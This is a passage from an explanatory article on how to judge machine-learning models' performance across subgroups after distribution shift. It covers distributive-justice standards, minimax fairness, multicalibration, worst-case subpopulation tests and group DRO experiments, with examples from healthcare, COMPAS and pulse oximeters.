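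Part of a drop in performance may also come from the task becoming harder for any model. In the simulations of *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024), performance changed even for predictors that were ideal for the new distribution. If the best achievable accuracy falls from 90% to 80% while a model's accuracy falls from 88% to 79%, the model is closer to the best achievable accuracy than before. Developers rarely know the best achievable accuracy, but a model trained on plenty of new data can give a rough estimate.

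#### Finding the group with the largest drop

The decomposition by Cai and colleagues explains an average drop, which may be much smaller than the drop in some group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups with a large drop and then for its cause. The tester chooses a minimum group size and the largest acceptable rise in loss. The method then checks whether changed inputs, or a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, raised the loss beyond that limit in any sufficiently large group. If so, it tests which input variables could explain the change.

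The accuracy of a model for predicting public health insurance dropped by 13.7% on average when it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, and by 19.4% in a group containing about half the new data. Retraining the model for everyone raised overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected group, using the demographic variables the method had identified, raised overall AUC to 0.748. Retraining for everyone also seemed to harm another group, whose AUC was 0.418, compared with 0.664 after the targeted update. The uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap, so the size of the harm is unclear.

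The test can miss harmful changes. In simulations with 8,000 examples from each setting, it detected a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes in 56% of trials, and a harmful change in inputs in 94%. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that every group kept its performance, especially if that relation may have changed.

In the second case, Singh and colleagues moved a readmission-prediction model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy dropped by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a group containing 41.8% of the new patients. The method flagged the number of emergency department visits, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer found a significant drop due to changed inputs in any group.

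## What counts as acceptable performance

Singh and colleagues let the tester decide how large a rise in a group's loss is acceptable, and the wide definition also lets the tester choose the floor *c*. Test data can't determine either choice, because both depend on what people are owed. Philosophers' main positions on how benefits should be distributed correspond to four standards that a developer could apply to a model.

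### Four standards and their sources

$M_f(g,q)$ is the score of model *f* on subgroup *g* under condition *q*, and $M_{\text{old}}(g,q)$ is the score of whatever the model replaces, such as a doctor's judgement or an earlier program.

| Standard | Requirement under condition *q* | Philosophical root |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal performance | $M_f(g,q) = M_f(h,q)$ for all groups *g* and *h*, usually with some tolerance | Egalitarianism |
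| Best attainable worst group (maximin) | No available model has a higher $\min_g M(g,q)$ than *f* | Rawls's theory of justice |
| Absolute floor | $M_f(g,q) \ge c$ for every *g* | Sufficientarianism |
| No group worse off | $M_f(g,q) \ge M_{\text{old}}(g,q)$ for every *g* | The Pareto principle |

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) states the egalitarian principle that "it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others." Machine-learning researchers usually apply this by requiring equal error rates across groups. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) argue against that requirement in *Minimax Group Fairness*, though they call it one of the most intuitive notions of group fairness.

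Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are just only if they benefit the worst-off people. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) adapts this to groups, so that a decision rule passes if no other possible rule would give the worst-off group a greater expected benefit.

Parfit describes a related position, the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. This priority depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms, not on how they compare with others. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Unlike maximin, the Priority View allows a large enough benefit to better-off people to outweigh a small one to the worst off.

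The idea of a floor comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote about money in *On Inequality*: "What is morally important is that each should have enough." *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* gives a version for groups, in which every group's expected benefit must be above a threshold. If we replace the benefit with a performance score, this is almost exactly the wide definition under a single condition. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) argues that Frankfurt's original arguments have critical problems. It also points out that, for Frankfurt, what counts as enough can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. Using a single *c* for everyone doesn't allow for that variation.

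Frankfurt was also writing about individuals, while the wide definition is about groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) show how much this can matter in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* Suppose the threshold is what a person needs to survive. In one group, 95% of the members are just above it and 5% are far below, so the group's average is below the threshold. In another, 95% are just below and 5% are far above, so the average is above it. Only the second group meets a floor on group averages, even though nearly everyone in it lacks what they need to survive. An accuracy floor has a similar weakness. If a model is right about 90% of a group, that accuracy doesn't help the other 10%. If those people have something in common, they should probably be on the list of subgroups themselves.

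The fourth standard relies on the economic idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, build a version of this into training, with a simple default prediction as the baseline. One reason to use the old practice as the baseline instead is that people can reasonably object to a new system that serves them worse than the last one did. But if the old practice was poor, the standard is low. A model that misses 49% of pneumonia cases among women over 65 would pass if the old practice missed half of them.

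### Minimax group fairness

When the score is an error rate, maximin becomes minimax: choose the model whose highest group error is as low as possible. With $\varepsilon_g(f)$ for the error rate of model *f* on group *g*, the goal is

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \max_g \varepsilon_g(f).$$

Group DRO has the same goal but applies it to the training loss. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) adds a condition called "no unnecessary harm". The chosen model must be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one.

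Minimizing the worst group's error rate often brings some groups' error rates closer together, but it doesn't have to make them all equal. Suppose three groups start with error rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, and the developer can improve the first group's results only by making the second group's worse. Training lowers the first group's error rate and raises the second's until both are at, say, 25%. The third group can stay at 10%, because making its results worse wouldn't help the others. Even with only two groups, the error rates can remain unequal if one group's outcome is so hard to predict that making the other group's results worse wouldn't help.

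A short argument shows that equalizing can never do better than this for any group. Take any model that gives every group the same error *e*. Its highest group error is also *e*. The minimax model has the lowest possible highest error, so

$$\varepsilon_g(f^*) \le \max_h \varepsilon_h(f^*) \le e \quad \text{for every } g.$$

Every group therefore does at least as well with the minimax model as with a model that performs equally well for all groups. Martinez and colleagues point out that a policymaker who insists on equality can start from the minimax model and make it worse for the better-served groups. They leave that decision to the policymaker.

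Diana and colleagues measured the difference on the COMPAS data, which records whether 4,904 people arrested in a Florida county were arrested again within two years. They grouped people by both race and sex. With the minimax model, the worst group's error was about 0.325, and other groups' errors were as low as 0.295. An algorithm that forced the errors to be equal raised every group's error to between 0.38 and 0.39, including that of the group with the highest error under the minimax model. The comparison used a simple classifier and the same data for training and testing. The size of the gap may therefore not carry over to other models, but its direction follows from the argument above.

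They also solve a relaxed problem, which is more useful for the wide definition:

$$\min_f \varepsilon(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varepsilon_g(f) \le \gamma \text{ for every } g.$$

Here $\varepsilon(f)$ is the error over the whole population and γ is a cap on each group's error. If the metric is accuracy, this is the same as setting a floor of *c* = 1 − γ and choosing the model with the fewest errors overall among those that meet it. Solving the minimax problem beforehand shows whether any available model can meet a given floor. If the lowest attainable worst-group error is 25%, none can meet an 80% accuracy floor.

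The relaxed problem also shows how much a stricter floor raises overall error. In the COMPAS data, the model with the lowest overall error wrongly predicted a new arrest for about 37% of the people in its worst group who weren't arrested again. Capping this false positive rate at 5% for every group gave an overall error of 0.39. Capping it at zero raised the overall error to 0.44, because the model then had to predict that nobody would be arrested again.

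Minimax methods have practical limits. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness software toolkit, notes that they give nearly the same result as ordinary training when the ordinary model already performs as well as possible on its worst group. They are also sensitive to bad data in small groups. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) explains that someone who can corrupt 1% of a dataset can force a high error on a group that makes up about 1% of it, which ruins the worst-group performance these methods are meant to improve.

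### The levelling-down objection

Equal performance as a standard faces a well-known objection, which Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. Parfit imagines blinding the sighted without giving their eyes to anyone. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that this would be better in one way, although it would benefit nobody. Parfit reports that many people find this conclusion absurd.

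In machine learning, levelling down means closing a performance gap by making the model worse for the groups it serves best. Of the three models compared earlier, the one with the smallest gap was less accurate for both groups than one of the others. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes a real case. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as jobs, to reduce differences between the groups that see them. The differences shrank according to the settlement's measures. But the change also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer of these ads, and nothing in the measures prevented that.

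Egalitarians usually reply that they care about more than equality. They can accept that blinding the sighted would be far worse overall, because the loss in well-being outweighs any gain in equality. Parfit anticipated this reply, and his objection is that levelling down is not good in any respect, even one that other considerations outweigh. Parfit (2012) adds that a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are right. O'Brien (2018), in *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection*, also finds the usual reply inadequate, but as an answer to the charge that egalitarians must sometimes favor levelling down all things considered.

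Another reply gives up the claim that inequality is bad in itself. On what Parfit calls the deontic view, inequality is objectionable when it is unjust, which depends on how it came about. Someone who holds this view can believe that there is reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the worse off. Parfit accepts that this avoids the objection. Egalitarians can also value equality for its effects, since inequality can cause conflict or put some people in the power of others. Unequal accuracy in a model can have harmful effects too. If people compete for a fixed number of jobs and a screening model recognizes good candidates better in one group, the other group may lose places, so reducing the model's accuracy for the first group can benefit the second.

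These replies may well save egalitarianism as a moral view, since a philosopher can weigh equality against other values. They do less to defend equal performance as a pass-or-fail test, because a test that checks only the gap between groups gives no weight to anything else. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that a developer can't achieve equality by making the model worse for the better-served group. That works when the worse-served group can catch up, but when it can't, no model passes the combined test, and the developer needs another standard to choose between the available models.

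*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that a fairness constraint can harm the worse-off group it is meant to help if the regulator is wrong about what that group's members want from the system.

### Four hard cases

The standards often agree, so cases where they disagree are more useful to examine. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the population and group B makes up 10%. The old practice is correct for 85% of group A and 74% of group B under every condition. The floor for each group is 80%, and the largest gap allowed under the equality standard is two percentage points.

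| Case | A | B | Equal performance | Maximin | Floor | No group worse off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shift lowers both groups from 92% | 70% | 70% | Pass | Depends on the other models | Fail | Fail |
| B's outcome is harder to predict, and 76% is the best any model can do | 95% | 76% | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Model X, if X and Y are the only models | 95% | 79% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
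| Model Y, if X and Y are the only models | 81% | 80% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A shift lowers A from 99% and B from 98% | 96% | 85% | Fail | Depends on the other models | Pass | Pass |

In the first case, the model fails many more people than before, but equally across groups. It still meets a standard of equal performance, as would the face detectors whose skin-type difference vanished in dim light. It may also satisfy maximin. If no available model does better in the new conditions, 70% is the best attainable result, even if it isn't good enough to use. A uniform decline can count as a failure only under a standard that refers to a level of performance, whether a floor or that of the old practice.

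**One group is harder to predict.** In the second case, the developers can pass the equality test only by making the model worse for A. They also can't meet the floor for B, although they have done as well as anyone could. Parfit quotes Rawls's view that a situation nobody can alter raises no question of justice. That may excuse the developers, but people can still decide whether to use the model. The old practice is right about only 74% of B, so refusing to use the model would lower accuracy for B by two points. A system can therefore fall short of robustness for B and still be the best option for B. A failed robustness claim should prompt a search for better inputs or more human checking, but it doesn't by itself show that people should stop using the system.

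Han and colleagues propose a standard designed for such differences. They measure how much of the possible improvement each group receives:

$$\rho_g(f) = \frac{b_g - r_g(f)}{b_g - r_g^{\min}}.$$

Here $r_g(f)$ is the group's risk under model *f*, $b_g$ is its risk under a baseline such as predicting the average for everyone, and $r_g^{\min}$ is the lowest risk that any available model achieves for that group. The developer then chooses the model with the highest minimum ρ. If the baseline is one of the available models, no group has a higher risk under the chosen model than under the baseline, because the baseline has a ρ of zero for every group and so the highest minimum is at least zero.

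Their example predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age, which is about ten times as informative for non-white workers. One existing method minimizes the largest regret, the difference between a group's risk and the lowest risk it could have had. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so predicting the average income for everyone would have served white workers better. The new method gave both groups 57%. Such differences in possible improvement seem to be common. The two groups differed by more than a quarter in 73% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and input. These were simple models with one input each, and richer models might show smaller differences.

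If the old practice is one of the available models, a developer could use it as the baseline and so combine maximin with the no-worse-off standard. But the guarantee covers only the data for which the developer chose the model, and can fail after a shift. Relative improvement also doesn't show whether performance is acceptable, because a group that gets 57% of a small possible improvement may still have poor predictions.

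**Meeting a floor can add many errors overall.** Model Y meets the floor and Model X misses it by one point. Among 1,000 people, Y makes one fewer error than X in group B and 126 more in group A. Maximin also favors Y, since it puts any gain for the worst group ahead of all losses to other groups. On the Priority View, Y would be better only if an error in B were more than 126 times as bad as one in A, which is hard to believe when A's accuracy under Y is nearly as low as B's. This is the strongest case against judging models by a floor alone. Training a separate model for each group could avoid the trade-off, but Diana and colleagues note that using protected attributes such as race to make predictions can be illegal in areas like credit and insurance.

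**Performance can fall sharply and stay above the floor.** In the last case, B's error rate rises from 2% to 15%, and the model still passes. It would presumably fail under NIST's definition, which requires a system to maintain its level of performance. A tester could also limit the size of the drop, but that would penalize the model for its earlier accuracy. A model that went from 86% to 85% would meet the limit, although it was never more accurate for B than the model that fell from 98%. It seems more sensible to require the floor and report the drop as a warning, particularly if people learned to trust the model when it was 98% accurate and no longer check its answers.

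The floor fits the word "acceptable" best of the four standards because it is a level applied to each group separately. The other three still help decide what to do when a model fails or when several models pass.

### Who sets the floor, and for which use

A developer who sets the minimum acceptable score after seeing the results can put it just below the model's lowest score, so the model will always pass. The minimum should therefore be set before the test, preferably by someone with less to gain. Regulators could set it, but they may not know which errors matter most to the people affected. *Protecting the Protected Group* points out that a rule based on people's welfare requires knowledge of their preferences, which are private. The most direct remedy is to ask them.

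The floor should also differ by use. A phone that fails to recognize its owner's face can ask for a passcode, while a missed cancer may have no such fallback. The floor could also differ between groups if the same error does more harm in one of them. But it shouldn't be lower for a group just because the model does worse there, since that would again be setting the floor to fit the results.

Pulse oximeters show how a regulator handles this. These devices, which are not usually machine-learning systems, shine light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood, and they can miss low oxygen levels in people with darker skin. In 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limited the error of ordinary finger sensors to 3 percentage points. The error is a root mean square, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, and it covers all the participants together.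 If 15% of participants have dark skin, a device could have an error of 6 points for them and 2 points for everyone else and still pass, because

$$\sqrt{0.15 \times 6^2 + 0.85 \times 2^2} \approx 2.97.$$

The FDA proposed stricter recommendations in 2025, after advisory meetings and studies of real-world use. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that the draft calls for at least 150 participants across three skin-tone groups. The FDA says a manufacturer whose device passes could add a label stating that it performs comparably across skin tones. The proposal therefore adds a form of equal performance to the existing limit on error.

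In Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and other researchers welcome the new guidelines but warn that they could cause unintended harm unless they are refined. Compliance with the earlier guidance was poor. Only 25% of the summaries published for cleared oximeters since 2013 mention testing on diverse skin tones, according to Sleep Review. In *Pulse Oximeter 510(k) Map*, Chen still described the new guidance as a draft in June 2026.

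## Which subgroups count

The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters specifies three skin-tone groups, so a manufacturer knows whom to test. The wide definition requires acceptable performance for "every subgroup", and no imperfect model can meet that requirement if we take it literally. Suppose a model is right about 9,900 of 10,000 patients. The 100 patients it gets wrong are a subgroup, and its accuracy on them is zero. In general, if *g* is the set of people a model misclassifies under condition *q*, then *M*(*g*, *q*) = 0, and the robustness claim fails for any floor above zero.

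*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about fairness. One could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. The paper compares this to overfitting, because the accuser chooses the group to match the errors.

Even ideal probabilities fail such a test. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine an algorithm that predicts a year ahead that a city has an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days. It rains on eight of them, so the forecast could hardly have been better. But 80% was far too high for the two dry days, which nobody could have picked out in advance.

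A tester can avoid the most obvious version of the problem by not defining groups through the model's answer and the right answer together. Either one alone is fine for measuring accuracy, as with waterbirds on land (defined partly by the right answer) or the patients a model flags (defined by its own answer). But a list of 100 patient record numbers could pick out exactly the same people as "the patients the model got wrong", so the tester also has to limit where the groups come from, how complicated their definitions can be or how small they can get.

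### Groups protected by law, and their combinations

Anti-discrimination laws typically list attributes such as sex, race, religion, age and disability. Developers who use such a list don't choose the groups themselves, so they can't leave out one that their model serves badly. But legislators wrote these laws to prevent discrimination, not to predict where models fail, so the laws don't mention, say, patients whose hospital has an old scanner. The usual categories can also be too broad. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic groups than between them.

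A list of single attributes also misses combinations such as waterbirds on land, and the same can happen with people. Suppose four groups of equal size get these accuracies:

| | Men | Women | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| White | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Both | 85% | 85% | 85% |

With a floor of 80%, the model passes for men, women, Black people and white people, but fails for Black women and white men. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended it. Their example is a classifier that gives a positive decision to all Black men and white women and to nobody else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, men, women, Black people and white people each get positive decisions half the time.

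The best-known real case is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Alloula and colleagues cite it as evidence that ignoring combinations of attributes can completely hide a difference in performance. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments, common fairness methods often met their targets for single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations.

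Testing all combinations quickly becomes impractical. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, a group can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute, which gives 3^18, or about 387 million, possible groups. Kearns and colleagues deal with the smallest of these by weighting each group's treatment by its size. For false alarms, their condition is

$$\text{size}(g) \times |\text{FPR}(g) - \text{FPR}| \le \gamma,$$

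where FPR is the false positive rate, size(*g*) is the share of the population that belongs to *g* and should get a negative answer, and γ is the tolerance. If γ is 0.01, a group with a size of 20% may have a false positive rate 5 points away from the overall one. For a group with a size of 1%, the allowed difference is 100 points, so the condition gives it no protection at all. Some allowance for size is unavoidable, since a tester can't measure a tiny group accurately, but this one is a poor fit for a definition meant to protect small groups.

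Kearns and colleagues also show that a tester can search for a badly treated group without checking each one. The tester trains a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the second model does better than a constant guess, its rule, or the opposite of that rule, describes a group that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions about which computing problems are hard, no fast method can always find such a group, but ordinary learning methods often do. An audit can therefore prove that a group is doing badly, but a failed search is only moderate evidence that no group is.

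All this requires knowing who belongs to which group, and collecting that information can be difficult and risky. People may not want to disclose their religion or a disability, and a database of such facts can leak. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add that singling out groups for special treatment by sensitive attributes can be illegal. These are good reasons not to collect the data from every user. An audit needs it only for a test sample, which could consist of volunteers, and the model never has to receive it. Volunteers may differ from people who decline, so the results won't be perfect, but without such a sample nobody can tell whether the model meets the floor for these groups.

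### Every group that a simple rule can describe

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose protecting every sufficiently large group that a simple enough rule can define, whether or not the rule uses a sensitive attribute. The rule might be a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, but a list of 100 record numbers is too long.

They apply this idea to calibration and call the result multicalibration. For a group *S*, let $S_v$ be the members to whom the model gives a risk of *v*, and let $p_i$ be person *i*'s true probability of the outcome. The model is multicalibrated with tolerance α if

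$$\left|\frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{i \in S_v} p_i - v\right| \le \alpha$$

for every group *S* in the collection and every predicted value *v*, with an exception for at most a share α of each group. For example, suppose half the members of a community are certain to repay a loan and the other half are certain not to. A bank's model that gives them all a 50% chance is calibrated for the community as a whole. If a simple rule can identify the half who will repay, the model isn't multicalibrated, because it gives them 50% when the right figure is 100%.

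The algorithm builds such a model by repeated correction:

1. Start by predicting 50% for everyone.
2. For each group and each predicted value, compare the prediction with the rate of the outcome in labelled data, skipping sets of people that are too small.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, move the predictions for all those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

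If the model predicts a 20% risk for a set of women over 65 and 30% of them turn out to be ill, the algorithm raises their prediction to 30%. This may disturb the calibration of predictions for another group that some of them belong to, so the algorithm has to repeat its checks.

It can't go on forever, because each correction brings the predictions closer to the truth. If a correction moves *n* people by an amount *d*, and *d* is exactly the average error in their predictions, the total squared error changes by

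$$\sum_i (p_i - x_i)^2 - \sum_i (p_i - x_i - d)^2 = 2d \cdot nd - nd^2 = nd^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the old prediction. Suppose every correction affects at least 1% of the population and moves predictions by at least 0.1. Each one then lowers the average squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. The average squared error can't start above 0.25, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections. The real algorithm estimates the averages from a sample, which makes the bound looser.

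The same argument suggests that multicalibration should reduce accuracy very little, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a version of this. With limited data, multicalibration methods can still perform poorly. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, find that pushing multicalibration further can increase a model's overall loss, so the stopping point matters. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tasks on which ordinary calibration methods produced better multicalibration than setting aside part of the data to correct predictions for the groups. Choosing a more accurate model is still no substitute for multicalibration. In a simulation by Ye and Li, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) often had lower overall error than a linear model but could be more biased for particular subgroups.

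The largest practical test comes from Meta. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that companies have rarely used multicalibration partly because they would have to define every group by hand, and the right definitions can change with the law or company policy. Their method needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It builds decision trees from those features and the model's predictions to find where the predictions are off, and it keeps the original model if the first round of corrections doesn't help on held-out data. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method for 24 of 27 models. On another of Meta's platforms, it reduced overall calibration error for 86.0% of more than 120 models. These results measure overall performance, so they show that the corrections are practical at scale but not that any particular group got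 acceptable predictions.

Multicalibration doesn't guarantee each subgroup a minimum level of performance. As with ordinary calibration, a model can meet the requirement without telling ill people from healthy ones, if no simple rule separates them. Its way of choosing *G* is more useful for the wide definition, and works with other metrics too. In practice, researchers tend to use a smaller list. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) evaluates a fixed set of interpretable groups, which it describes as the common approach in practical experiments.

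#### Populations the developer has never seen

Multicalibration is also relevant to distribution shift, because a new population can be treated as a weighted subgroup of the old one. Suppose a researcher has data on health and deaths from one survey and wants to estimate the death rate in another population, for which only the health data are known. The usual method, propensity scoring, estimates how much more or less common each kind of person is in the new population and reweights the old data to match, which has to be repeated for every new population. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) instead train one model on the old data and average its predictions over the new people. They call the model universally adaptable if the resulting estimate is nearly as accurate as the one from propensity scoring for any new population.

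Let *w*(*x*) be how many times more common input *x* is in the new population than in the old one. If the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, and everyone in the new population resembles someone in the old one, then

$$E_{\text{new}}[y] - E_{\text{new}}[p(x)] = E_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,(y - p(x))\big],$$

where *y* is the outcome and *p*(*x*) the model's prediction. The left side is the error in the estimated death rate. The right side is the model's average error on the old data, weighted by *w*. Kim, Kern and colleagues use a version of multicalibration that keeps such weighted errors small for a whole class of weights, so it prepares the model for every population that the class can describe.

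They tested this on two US health surveys with about 20,000 people each. The death rate over 15 years was 27.67% in the first survey and 17.57% in the second. The table shows the size of the error, in percentage points, when they used the first survey to estimate death rates in the second:

| People in the second survey | First survey's death rate | Propensity score fitted to the group | Random forest | Multicalibrated random forest |
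| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 10.10 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 8.63 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| Black | 4.14 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 8.20 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

Multicalibration reduced the random forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups examined, all except people aged 75 and over. In 7 of the 12, it also had a smaller error than the group's own propensity score, although it used one model for all of them. But its error of 1.76 points for people aged 18 to 24 is large, because only 2.23% of them died, and reusing the first survey's rate would have been slightly better.

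The guarantee depends on choosing the right class of weights. In a second experiment, on voting rates, a model corrected with decision trees did well when the population changed in a tree-like way but had considerable errors when it changed according to a smooth formula. The method also can't account for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as when a new treatment lowers the death rate of otherwise similar people. The guarantee covers only averages, so a model can estimate a new population's death rate correctly while making poor predictions for individuals.

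### Every subpopulation above a minimum size

Another option is to fix only the attributes and a minimum size, and consider every subpopulation that meets them. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, call the chosen attributes *Z*. These might be age and race, or the region and year of a photograph. Let μ(*Z*) be the model's expected loss for people with attributes *Z*, and *s* the smallest share of the data that a subpopulation may have. The worst average loss is then

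$$W_s = \min_\eta \left\{\eta + \frac{1}{s}\,E\big[\max(\mu(Z) - \eta,\ 0)\big]\right\}.$$

The formula gives a tail average, $W_s$, which is the average expected loss of the worst-served share *s* of people. The best value of η is the loss that separates that share from everyone else.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of patient. A model's error rate is 40% for one kind, 20% for another, 10% for two and 5% for the other six, so its average error rate is 11%. The error rate is 40% for the worst-served 10% of patients, and it averages 30% for the worst-served 20% and 20% for the worst-served 40%. If accuracy must be at least 80%, the model meets that floor for every subpopulation that makes up at least 40% of patients. Li and colleagues propose reporting this minimum size as a certificate of robustness, where a smaller number is better. Here 40% is a bad result, because a group could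 include more than a third of all patients and still fall below the floor.

The method sorts people by their predicted losses. Sorting by actual losses would bring back the original problem, because the worst 11% would be exactly the patients the model got wrong. On one part of the data, the tester trains a second model to predict the loss from *Z*. On another part, the tester uses those predictions to find the worst-served share, then corrects the estimate by the difference between actual and predicted losses in that share. The result is roughly the actual average loss of the people the second model picked out without knowing their outcomes. The tester then swaps the parts and averages the results to use all the data.

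Li and colleagues applied this to four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They suggest choosing *s* based on the smallest group that clearly matters, which in this case was the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 and over, at 5% of the data. For the worst 5%, the loss was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well on the worst 5% as the more complex models, so its simplicity doesn't explain the poor results.

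In a second test, they compared four models that classify land use in satellite photographs. On pictures taken up to 2013, a network called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss (2.44, against 2.78 for a model based on CLIP), but the CLIP model did better on the worst-case measure. The CLIP model was also more accurate on pictures from 2016 to 2018, with 56% against 51%, and 38% against 31% for Africa, the worst region, though it still misclassified most of the African pictures. It is encouraging that the worst-case measure, which used no later pictures, pointed to the model that did better on them, but this is one comparison of four models.

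The worst subpopulation may never occur in practice. In the patient example, the worst 20% might combine women in their twenties with men over 80, and no hospital serves only those two groups. This matters less when the model passes, because if the worst case is above the floor, so is every realistic group of that size defined by the same attributes. When the model fails, the tester should check who is in the failing group before drawing conclusions. Choosing fewer attributes also helps, and Li and colleagues ran the satellite test both with only region and year and with all the available information. But a minimum size of 5% guarantees nothing for a group that makes up 1% of the population, however realistic that group is.

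### Groups nobody has named

All these methods rely on recorded attributes, and sometimes the one that matters is missing. Medical imaging researchers call this hidden stratification, where one category contains several distinct kinds of case and the model fails on some of them. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Neither rebalancing the data by sex nor altering the sex-specific parts of the images helped. Later research found that men and women in the data differed in how often they had chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using as signs of disease. When the researchers balanced the test data for these objects, performance was equal for both sexes.

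A developer can look for unlabeled subgroups automatically. One method clusters images by a network's internal features and checks whether any cluster has an unusually high error rate. Another uses a separate model to guess the missing group labels. Kumar's blur test on Waterbirds serves the same purpose.

With enough candidate groups, some will look bad by chance. Kearns and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that tried to search all possible subgroups. Researchers can check a suspicious group by writing down the rule that defines it and testing the rule on new data. If accuracy is 60% on the images used in the search but 90% on new images that fit the same rule, the group was probably an accident. Automatic methods also don't entirely remove the need for group labels. Alloula and colleagues point out that many methods that train without these labels still use them to choose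 settings.

### Groups for measuring and groups for repair

The chest X-ray case suggests that when a model does worse on one group, dividing the training data by that group may be the wrong way to fix the problem. Alloula and colleagues tested this by training 306 models on four datasets of images and text. For the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. They selected training images so that pacemakers usually appeared with the diagnosis, a link that held in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. The test images had no such link. They applied group DRO, balanced sampling and two other methods, using up to 15 ways of dividing the training data into subgroups.

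The other datasets had the same structure with different attributes. The table uses the X-ray terms for all of them, and shows averages for group DRO and balanced sampling:

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served sex | Performance gap between the sexes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
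| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Grouping by sex did not improve accuracy for the worse-served sex, while grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis raised it by more than seven points. The small losses in the table are within the variation between runs, but across all four methods and datasets, grouping by each dataset's equivalent of sex lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

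Men and women each already made up half the training data, so weighting them equally changed nothing, and pacemakers were still correlated with the diagnosis. Alloula and colleagues calculated how close reweighting by each grouping could bring the training data to the balanced test data, where a distance of zero is a perfect match. The distance was 0.527 before reweighting. It stayed there after reweighting by sex, fell to 0.113 with pacemaker and diagnosis, and reached zero with all three attributes. This distance predicted the models' performance well. The findings are also consistent with the poor results that Pfohl and colleagues got from grouping hospital patients by age, sex or race.

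Splitting groups more finely made no significant difference, so a more detailed list of subgroups is unlikely to do harm. Group DRO and balanced sampling still beat ordinary training when many group labels were wrong, although they did noticeably worse once the errors exceeded 10%. However, the experiments cover only misleading correlations, and a developer rarely knows the cause of a failure as precisely as Alloula and colleagues did.

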